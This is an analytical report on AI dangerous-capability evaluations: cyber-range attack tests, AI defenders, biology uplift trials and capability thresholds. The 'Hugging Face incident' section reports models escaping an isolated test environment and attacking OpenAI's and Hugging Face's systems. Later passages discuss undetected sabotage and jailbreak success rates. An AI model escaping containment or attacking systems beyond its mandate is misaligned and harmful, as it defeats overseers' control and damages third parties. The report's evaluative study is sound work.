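AISI tests models on whole attacks using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attack and defence. On its best-known range, The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Each model usually gets ten runs, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. A run of that length with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI reports the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that reached the end.

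The average number of steps completed gives partial credit, but it doesn't measure step accuracy. The steps come in sequence, so a model that can't get past step 12 scores 11 even if it could have done the 20 steps after it. Full completion requires every step to succeed eventually, but a model can retry a step as often as its budget allows, so a completed run may contain many errors.

### From half the steps to the whole attack

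AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Claude Mythos Preview an average of 22. In April 2026, Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten runs. Judged by the averages alone, Opus 4.6 would seem about three-quarters as capable as Mythos Preview, although it never completed the attack.

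These figures suggest that a few hard steps may have stopped most runs, although ten runs per model are too few to be sure. Three of Mythos Preview's runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. If it had been equally likely to get stuck at every step, its failed runs would have averaged only about 12. Under the same assumption, Opus 4.6 would have finished about one run in five, but it finished none. If a few hard steps do stop most runs, a model that learns to get past them could improve its completion rate very quickly.

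GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from such results whether a model lacks the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

Later models finished more often. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three. With so few runs, the improvement from three to six could be chance. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten runs, which no model had done before. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The earlier version had got stuck in the office part of that network, so its score of zero was little evidence of how well it could attack the equipment.

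By the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were completing nearly all of The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

Applying the product rule to single-skill scores would have predicted these results poorly. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks, each of which tests one skill. If every step of The Last Ones were that hard and allowed only one try, GPT-5.5 would finish about once in 48,000 runs. It did far better, probably because most steps are easier than the expert tasks and it could retry.

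### Adding defenders

The Last Ones leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult. AISI notes that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The models also started with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but did not conclude that it could attack well-defended ones.

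Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran attacks on the same simulated networks with and without an AI defender. Opus 4.6 was always the attacker, and it was also the defender in the results below. On the first two networks, the score is the number of hidden markers, or flags, the attacker captured within an hour.

| Network | No defender | AI defender covering the whole network |
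|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 flags |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 flags |
| Two linked organisations | 16 machines taken over | none |
| Technology company | 11 machines taken over in 4 h 11 min | 6 machines in 12 h 9 min |

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of defence. On the 30-machine network, the defenders stopped the attack by making every server unreachable, which a real company could not do without halting its business. In the two-organisation exercise, the undefended attacker had about 48 hours over several sessions, but the defended run lasted under seven hours. A weaker defender model also kept the attacker out in the same exercise, despite mostly protecting the wrong things, because the network was already fairly secure. In the two-organisation and technology-company exercises, the defenders knew the network's layout and had a 30-minute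 head start. The researchers ran each defender only once on those two networks, and some of the researchers work for the company that supplied the exercises.

The attacker still compromised the technology company's network, because the defender left a serious weakness in its own monitoring system. The weaker defender made no difference on that network. When a defender protected only one machine on the 30-machine network, the attacker captured 18 to 21 flags, about as many as with no defence.

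*CyberPersistBench* (2026) makes a larger comparison, testing whether agents can keep their access to a system after breaking in. Agents attempted 128 tasks, first with the system's built-in defences off and then with them on. Turning the defences on lowered success rates by 13 to 30 percentage points. Every agent then completed between 5.5% and 13.3% of the tasks, even though a task counted as completed if one of three attempts succeeded. The agents often mistook a blocked action for an ordinary error and tried almost the same thing again. In a network with human defenders, those repeated attempts would also have given the defenders more chances to notice the attack.

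An attacking agent can recover from being blocked if it can change its plan. *ZERO-APT* (2026) tests attacking agents against an AI defender at three levels of intensity. Some agents used each block to work out which route to avoid. For agents that did not replan after a block, a single failure usually ended the attack at the highest level.

There is also some evidence that the ability to avoid detection has improved more slowly than other hacking skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a security company that tested the model with OpenAI, compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol:

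| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on simulated networks, short tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws, short tasks | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion, short tasks | 51% | 52% |
| Complete multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Success on complete scenarios more than doubled while evasion scores hardly changed, so the scenarios evidently did not depend much on the evasion skills that the short tasks measured. There are only 22 short tasks across all three categories, so the evasion scores come from a few problems.

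### A hardened network

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, addresses some weaknesses of its earlier ranges. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. The network follows many recommended security practices, runs automatic protection on its machines, and has no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI spent five months building the range, with help from a security company and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

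In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both newer models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, give the details:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
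|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, by the same calculation as the rule of three. But they rule out the possibility that the model succeeds only in a lucky run. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

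The test was still easier than an attack on a well-run company. Zorz reports that the range had no security team and no human or AI response to an intrusion. Some standard protections were off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small, with no real users. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do without them, which may be more than the public can get them to do.

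Targets described as "hardened" also vary widely in difficulty. GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's hardened network in all 11 completed runs, but Irregular reports no successful attacks by the same model on Irregular's fully hardened targets.

### The trend in task length

AISI also measures time horizons, much as METR does, but on hacking tasks and at an 80% success rate. In the setup AISI describes, an agent gets up to 2.5 million tokens for each self-contained task, a fortieth of the limit on the ranges. Task lengths come from experts' actual completion times for over a third of the tasks and from experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

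In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in about 16 months instead of 27. Leaving out any one model kept the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

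The tasks had become too short to measure the best models. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, yet it finished the 20-hour attack on The Last Ones in at most six of ten runs. The attack is longer, and it also requires the model to connect many steps across several machines, which the separate tasks do not test.

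An 80% success rate is also too low for a long chain. An attacker who must complete four tasks at the 80% horizon, with only one try at each, succeeds 41% of the time. The trend is good evidence that models can do longer hacking tasks, but, as AISI acknowledges, it does not show how well they would do against defended, real-world systems.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked real systems that nobody had asked them to attack. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI wrote that the models got out and broke into parts of its own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes this to the models' attempts to solve the test. An unreleased research model was responsible for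 much of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

The incident shows that AI agents can complete a multi-step attack outside a simulation, against a company with real defences, but not that they can do so without mistakes. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reports that at least 1,200 agents took part, that they began probing Hugging Face on 13 May, and that the company had to rebuild about a third of its systems. OpenAI's report also describes an outage that the agents caused in OpenAI's own systems in early July, before the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents therefore had weeks of attempts, and at least one conspicuous side effect did not stop them. The attack was an error-tolerant task in practice because nobody responded in time.

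One incident is not enough to calculate a success rate. The agents also had advantages that an outside attacker might lack, including a large supply of computing power and a starting point inside OpenAI. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, and it says the monitoring on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the incident is also hard to compare with its failure on Zero Energy, because the unreleased model did much of the work. But the incident shows that a hardened range is a limited stand-in for real targets, since a model that can't get through Zero Energy may still be dangerous to an organisation with weaker security or slower defenders.

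Other real attacks have combined AI with human help. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which AI did almost all of the work. Booz Allen says AI can now carry out much of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical points. Those people can correct the agent before a mistake ends the attack, so an attacker does not need an agent that can finish alone. AISI's Zero Energy test did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

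### Where the scores overstated attack ability

Partial scores overstated the ability to finish an attack. On average, Opus 4.6 completed half the steps of the attack on The Last Ones, an undefended network, but it never finished. Scores on undefended networks also overstated the ability to attack defended ones. GPT-5.6 Sol completed nearly all of The Last Ones but failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which is defended.

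The partial scores were a poor measure of what a model could finish at the time, but they were useful for anticipating what the next models might do. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones about two months after the release of Opus 4.6, and the two Astra models succeeded on Zero Energy in the same year that GPT-5.6 Sol failed.

They were a better guide to the search for flaws, which also tolerates errors in real work. Irregular also tested the models on 226 challenges that use current software and devices, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products. Most challenges remained unsolved, including all of the hardest ones, but an attacker can ignore the failures and use the flaws the model found.

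The largest remaining uncertainty is how well AI models can attack networks where people respond to alarms. The experiments with AI defenders suggest that scores from undefended ranges can greatly overstate how well models would do on such networks, but most of that evidence comes from models older than the Astra generation. AISI has not yet reported how the Astra models do when detection can end the attack.

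## Biological weapons evaluations as a test case

People who write about dangerous AI often use biological weapons as their example of a chain that breaks at its weakest link. Someone would have to plan the work, obtain materials and carry out many laboratory procedures, and a failure at any point could stop the project. Anthropic describes such processes as "prone to failure" and full of bottlenecks in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is the document in which a developer publishes a model's test results.)

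The example is only partly right, because people can repeat a lot of laboratory work. A failed procedure usually uses up time and materials, but the worker can then start again. Repetition helps more when failures show sooner. Suppose a procedure works 30% of the time, attempts are independent, and the worker has eight weeks. If a failure shows within a week, the worker can make eight attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. If it shows only after four weeks, the worker can make two attempts, and the chance is 51%. With five such procedures in a row and eight weeks for each, the chance of finishing is 74% in the first case and 3% in the second.

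Repetition also helps less when a procedure depends on hands-on skill. A novice who can't tell why an attempt failed may make the same mistake next time, so the attempts are not independent.

Developers and researchers use three main kinds of evaluation, which tolerate very different amounts of error:

| Evaluation | What counts | Errors it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Share of answers that are right | Many, since each wrong answer costs only its own marks |
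| Written plan, graded by experts | Points for content, sometimes with a count of fatal errors | Many if graders count points, none if they require a plan that would work |
| Laboratory trial | Whether the finished sample meets a standard | Any number of failed attempts, but few or no faults in the final sample |

### Question sets

The best-known question set is the Virology Capabilities Test. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to a note published by METR (2026). The experts' average score was 22%. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%.

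The product rule can't be used to estimate the chance of finishing real work from these scores, just as it couldn't with AISI's single-skill hacking tests. If 22% were the experts' chance of success at each step, they would complete five steps in a row about once in 1,900 attempts, yet virologists routinely complete five-step experiments. The score is useful mainly for comparing a model's knowledge with an expert's.

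Anthropic also gives its models two long tasks that cover the design of a complex laboratory process from start to finish, with partial credit. It sets a mark on each test above which it considers a result notable:

| Model | Virology questions | Long task 1 | Long task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
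| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Anthropic's mark | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

These tests no longer distinguish one model from the next. All three models are far above the mark on the virology questions, and small differences on the other tests may have little to do with ability. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 lost points on the long tasks because it wrote shorter answers and often skipped sub-steps that the grading rewards. This brought its score on the first task below 0.80, but Anthropic did not regard it as less capable.

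A stricter automated test gives a much lower result. The model must produce a DNA design for each of ten targets, and a grader checks every design against five criteria. Mythos 5.1 met all five for only one target, although every model got full marks on two of the criteria. The product rule predicts this gap between single criteria and complete designs. But Anthropic has doubts about this test too, because the grader may reject some designs that would work and accept others that would not. The company plans to drop the test.

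OpenAI also uses question sets. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October for a life-sciences model, includes sets on laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and virology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside evaluation, describes OpenAI's newest flagship model as "highly capable" on SecureBio's biology benchmarks, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump.

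High scores can lead a company to act before anyone has shown that a novice could finish the work. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it took the precaution of treating the system as having reached the company's "High" level in biology, but said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

### Counting the errors that would sink a plan

A written plan is closer to the real task, because its parts have to work together. In a trial for the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training, but no weapons background, up to 16 hours each to write a complete plan for a difficult piece of published virology. Graders scored the plans on a 96-point scale and also checked 18 "critical-failure gates", errors that would each make the whole procedure fail.

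The points are an error-tolerant score for a plan, and the gates are a score for the same plan that allows no failures. The last column below is calculated, not measured, and shows how often a plan would contain no critical failure if all 18 gates were equally hard and independent.

| Who wrote the plans | Number of plans | Average critical failures | Plans with none, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
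| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 | 0.1% |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 0.7% |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 | 1% |
| Anthropic's mark for notable capability | – | below 1.8 | above 15% |

No participant produced a complete plan. The best plan written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, as did the best with Opus 4.6. Yet the partial scores look respectable. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's results, reports average scores from 0.27 of the available points for biologists with only the internet to 0.68 for the model working alone. A plan with two-thirds of the points and four critical failures would not work if someone followed it as written.

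The groups were small, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days while the others had three, so the order of the two Opus models means little. The independence assumption is also doubtful. All five plans that Mythos Preview wrote alone had between three and five critical failures. This could be chance, but nearly every plan may also have failed at the same few gates, much as most runs on AISI's The Last Ones seem to have stopped at a few hard steps. If so, the number of complete plans could rise as suddenly as the number of completed attacks did on The Last Ones.

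A model that just met Anthropic's mark, an average of 1.8 failures per plan, would still produce few or no working plans. About 15% of its plans would pass every gate if the failures were independent, and none would if every plan had one or two failures. Anthropic adds that even with a perfect plan, a large gap would remain between writing the procedure and carrying it out.

The count can also understate how useful a plan is, because it is based on the assumption that someone follows the plan without thinking. A person who recognised a fatal error on reading the plan, or after one failed attempt, could correct it and continue.

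### Newer models, different scales

The 18-gate trial does not appear in the list of evaluations for Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1, so there is no later count to compare with the 4.3. Anthropic used other exercises for these models. In one, for Mythos 5 in June 2026, five teams of three non-experts wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario. The teams said the model had helped moderately or a lot with most parts, but scrutiny revealed critical gaps in every plan. Reviewers noted that the model underestimated how failure rates in laboratory work compound.

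For Mythos 5.1, experts developed scenarios with the model, then rated how much it had helped (uplift, from 0 to 4) and whether the plan was feasible (from 0 to 3). The biology experts gave a median uplift of 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time, and rated the scenarios as largely feasible. When Anthropic's science fellows tried a similar exercise, reviewers considered their plans only marginally feasible. Both groups used the same model, so much of the difference probably came from the users. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward.

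Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

The newest results are for Claude Mythos 5.2, from passages of its November card quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the two exercises, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without it. But no report to date had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Time saved is an error-tolerant measure, so it can rise while the stricter feasibility score stays low. A report can save three weeks of reading and still describe something that would not work.

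A defensive exercise gave the strongest sign that models can replace scarce expertise. Anthropic paired biologists with people skilled at using AI and asked them to plan how to protect a crop from a disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three teams of general biologists beat all three teams that included a specialist. A random ranking would produce that result one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the teams with specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

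The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) sorts its biology tests by level of danger, with separate groups for "High" and "Critical" capability. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several exploratory tests. One comes closer to execution than a written plan does, because it measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow, with harmless organisms, the model can carry out on its own.

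### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a laboratory whether people could do the work by hand, which plans and simulations can't show. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

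Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Nobody taught participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the companies' safety filters off. GPT-5 became available partway through. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

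The main measure was completion of all three core tasks:

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Rates the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Average forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result, all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Actual result, growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI did not raise the completion rate, and both groups did far worse than anyone had predicted. The AI group did somewhat better on individual tasks. It had a higher success rate on four of the five, and its members who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. The difference in success at growing cells just missed statistical significance among all participants but was significant among those who attended nearly every session.

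The AI group's advantage was clearer in partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are not independent, because the steps come in sequence and a group in which more people start a task will tend to stay ahead at each later step. A statistical model that accounts for the order gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

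The AI group fell behind only on the final step of the DNA task. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. AI users made their first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but both groups requested the correct ones about equally often. Working faster on most steps did not help people who then got stuck on the part where the model's advice was wrong.

The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the group without AI managed it. Hands-on skill was therefore not always the obstacle. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, AI users came to think the models helped them less, while the other group increasingly believed that AI would have helped.

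### What the trial can rule out

Only nine people finished, so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 250 people in each group.

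After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues chose to combine all five tasks in one analysis. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Small gains can compound just as small errors do. If success on each of three independent tasks became 1.4 times as likely, success on all three would become 2.7 times as likely. But the estimate for the core sequence was only 1.3, so the trial shows no sign of such compounding.

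The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. A completion rate of 5% or 6% is therefore probably too high for a novice who has to do everything. But participants also had to stop after eight weeks, could not study between sessions, and could not ask another person for help. A determined group would have none of these limits. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, an essay by someone who worked on the trial, concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

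### Older models and unskilled users

The trial is good evidence that the question scores of mid-2025 models overstate what novices can finish with their help. One of the models available to the novices had outscored nearly all the virologists who took the test, yet the novices completed the work no more often than people with a search engine. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not recognise a wrong answer. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the virology questions partly test the ability to read images.

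The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, and no laboratory trial of similar size with those models appears to have been published. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They also note that newer biology tools make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, the kind of mistake that held back their participants. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

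A more skilled user could also get further with the same model. Plans written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures. If we again assume that failures are independent, about 10% of plans would have none left after the user fixed half of them, and 65% would have none left after the user fixed 90%. But the people who wrote those plans were already trained biologists, and the 4.3 failures remained after they had checked the model's work as well as they could. Fixing most of the rest would probably take a specialist in the field. Anthropic found that such experts could already construct largely feasible scenarios, so the model mainly saves them time. How much it helps is uncertain for people in between, who have enough training to do the laboratory work but not enough to plan it alone.

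Testing that group would require a different trial from the one Active Site ran. GovAI's essay recommends starting pilot studies of experts now and repeating laboratory trials about every six months, because a careful trial takes longer than the interval between model releases. Active Site's results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by April Anthropic was reporting on Mythos Preview.

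Computer-based trials are quicker than laboratory trials. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices with and without AI on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. If the same people then attempted the laboratory tasks, researchers could measure how much of an advantage on the computer-based problems carries over to laboratory work. Until someone does this, a rise in question scores is a reason to run another laboratory trial, but it can't replace one. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's current exercises would give advance warning of a sudden improvement, and wants the company to state what result would have changed its decision.

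## Setting thresholds for dangerous capability

Developers and regulators set dangerous capability thresholds to decide in advance which abilities call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each kind of risk. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, and must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be enough.

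Some thresholds are less binding. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, less careful ones might set the pace of development.

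If a capability threshold is too high, or the tests miss an ability, a company adds safeguards only after people can already use the model to do harm. If the threshold is too low, the company restricts a model that poses little danger, which hurts legitimate users.

OpenAI had to weigh both errors with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and it paused internal work that used the model without meeting stricter security rules. Three and a half weeks later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

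Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits will also block some work by agencies and businesses to fix their own weaknesses. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

A simple calculation shows how sure a company should be before it acts. Let q be the chance that the model is dangerous, M the cost of leaving a dangerous model unrestricted, and F the cost of restricting a harmless one. Restriction is worthwhile if q × M is greater than (1 − q) × F, which means

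q > F / (F + M)

If leaving a dangerous model unrestricted would do 50 times as much harm as restricting a safe one, a company should restrict the model once the chance of danger exceeds about 2%. That supports acting when a dangerous ability can't be ruled out, as OpenAI did in August, instead of waiting for proof. But the threshold depends on the ratio of the two harms, which are hard to estimate, and people who disagree about thresholds often disagree about that ratio.

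### What the thresholds specify

Companies could define a threshold by a success rate, by uplift (how much the model improves what a person can do), or by a description of an ability. The table shortens the wording of the main thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Threshold | What the model can do | How the threshold defines it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Uplift, with no figure |
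| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | Replace the scarce experts that a well-funded team would otherwise need | Described ability, covering the whole process |
| Anthropic, sabotage | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Described ability |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Replace all the company's researchers at up to five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Described ability, or a speed |
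| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help with known threats | Uplift over the tools of 2021, with no figure |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the full cycle without people | Uplift, or a described ability |
| OpenAI High, hacking | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Described ability |
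| OpenAI Critical, hacking | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Described ability |
| OpenAI Critical, self-improvement | Act as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Described ability, or a speed |

None of them gives a success rate. The numbers that do appear concern cost or the speed of research.

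The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on uplift for weapons and hacking. A model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels when its help would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on how likely an attempt is to succeed and how many people try, so this wording comes closest to including a success rate, but it sets no figure either.

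The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets the companies that sign it set the levels. They have to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They also have to allow a safety margin for weak testing and for improvements after the test.

It is hard to know what "significant" help means without a success rate. Suppose 1,000 novices attempt a dangerous project and a model doubles each one's chance of completing it. If the chance rises from 0.01% to 0.02%, the expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to 0.2. If it rises from 5% to 10%, the expected number rises from 50 to 100, an increase 500 times as large.

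A model can cross either of OpenAI's hacking thresholds by finding and exploiting flaws, which tolerates failed attempts, or by carrying out a whole attack, which may not. OpenAI's evidence on Astra mostly concerned the first route. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also took control of a computer through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

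These were complete exploit chains, so OpenAI did not count partial successes. For this part of the threshold, the success rate per attempt hardly matters as long as attempts are cheap to run and private.

OpenAI's 2025 framework lists "long-range autonomy", the ability to complete long sequences of actions without human direction, as a research category. This means that OpenAI studies it but has not set High and Critical levels for it. Constantin reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so this may change.

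### How many attempts a failure leaves

Whether a low success rate is reassuring depends on what a failure costs the person trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, attempts are independent, and failures have no consequences. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 2%, the chance is 87% after 100 attempts. If each attempt costs $100, a success costs $5,000 on average.

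Now suppose that each failure has a probability d of ending the campaign, perhaps because defenders notice the intruder or the police make an arrest. The attacker succeeds at once with probability p. Otherwise, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), the attempt fails but the attacker can start again in the same position. Writing S for the chance of eventual success gives

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d) × S

and solving for S gives

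S = p / (p + d(1 − p))

If half of all failures end the campaign, a 2% success rate per attempt leads to eventual success only 4% of the time. The table compares other values, with no limit on the number of attempts except in the first column:

| Success per attempt | 100 free attempts | 1% of failures end the campaign | 10% do | 50% do | All do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 18% | 17% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
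| 2% | 87% | 67% | 17% | 4% | 2% |
| 20% | nearly 100% | 96% | 71% | 33% | 20% |

When the attacker's success rate per attempt (p) and the share of failed attempts that defenders stop (d) are both small, the attacker is more likely than not to succeed if p is greater than d. A 2% success rate is therefore dangerous against defenders who stop 1% of failed attempts, but much less dangerous against defenders who stop half of them.

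The formulas also show which measure of repeated runs suits each kind of harm:

| Activity | What a failure costs | Relevant measure |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a private copy of a program for flaws | Computing time | pass@k with a large k |
| Repeating a laboratory procedure | Materials and perhaps weeks of work | pass@k with a small k |
| Breaking into a network whose defenders respond | Possibly the whole campaign | Success in a single run, combined with d |
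| Sabotage that has to stay hidden through many actions | Discovery | pass^k, or the product rule if the actions differ |

When every action must go unnoticed, even a capable system may rarely succeed. If it can hide each action 90% of the time and needs to hide 20 of them, it succeeds in about 12% of attempts. Under Anthropic's recommendations for the sabotage threshold, a developer may use this kind of evidence to argue that its models can't yet carry out sabotage undetected.

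Attempts are often not independent, though. A model with an average success rate of 2% might always succeed against 2% of targets and never against the rest. A hundred attempts on one target would then be no better than one. But an attacker who doesn't care which organisation to rob could try 100 different targets and would still have an 87% chance of at least one success. A company that tests its model repeatedly on a single simulated network would miss this risk.

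Safeguards have to work every time, so their failure rates also compound over repeated attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a user could make ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 59% against Astra and more than 99% against Sol. Banning users would reduce that chance more than a small improvement in refusals would. If half of the refused attempts led to a ban that the user couldn't get around, the chance of ever getting past Astra would fall to 16%. These figures only illustrate the effect, because real users would also face OpenAI's other protections and could open new accounts.

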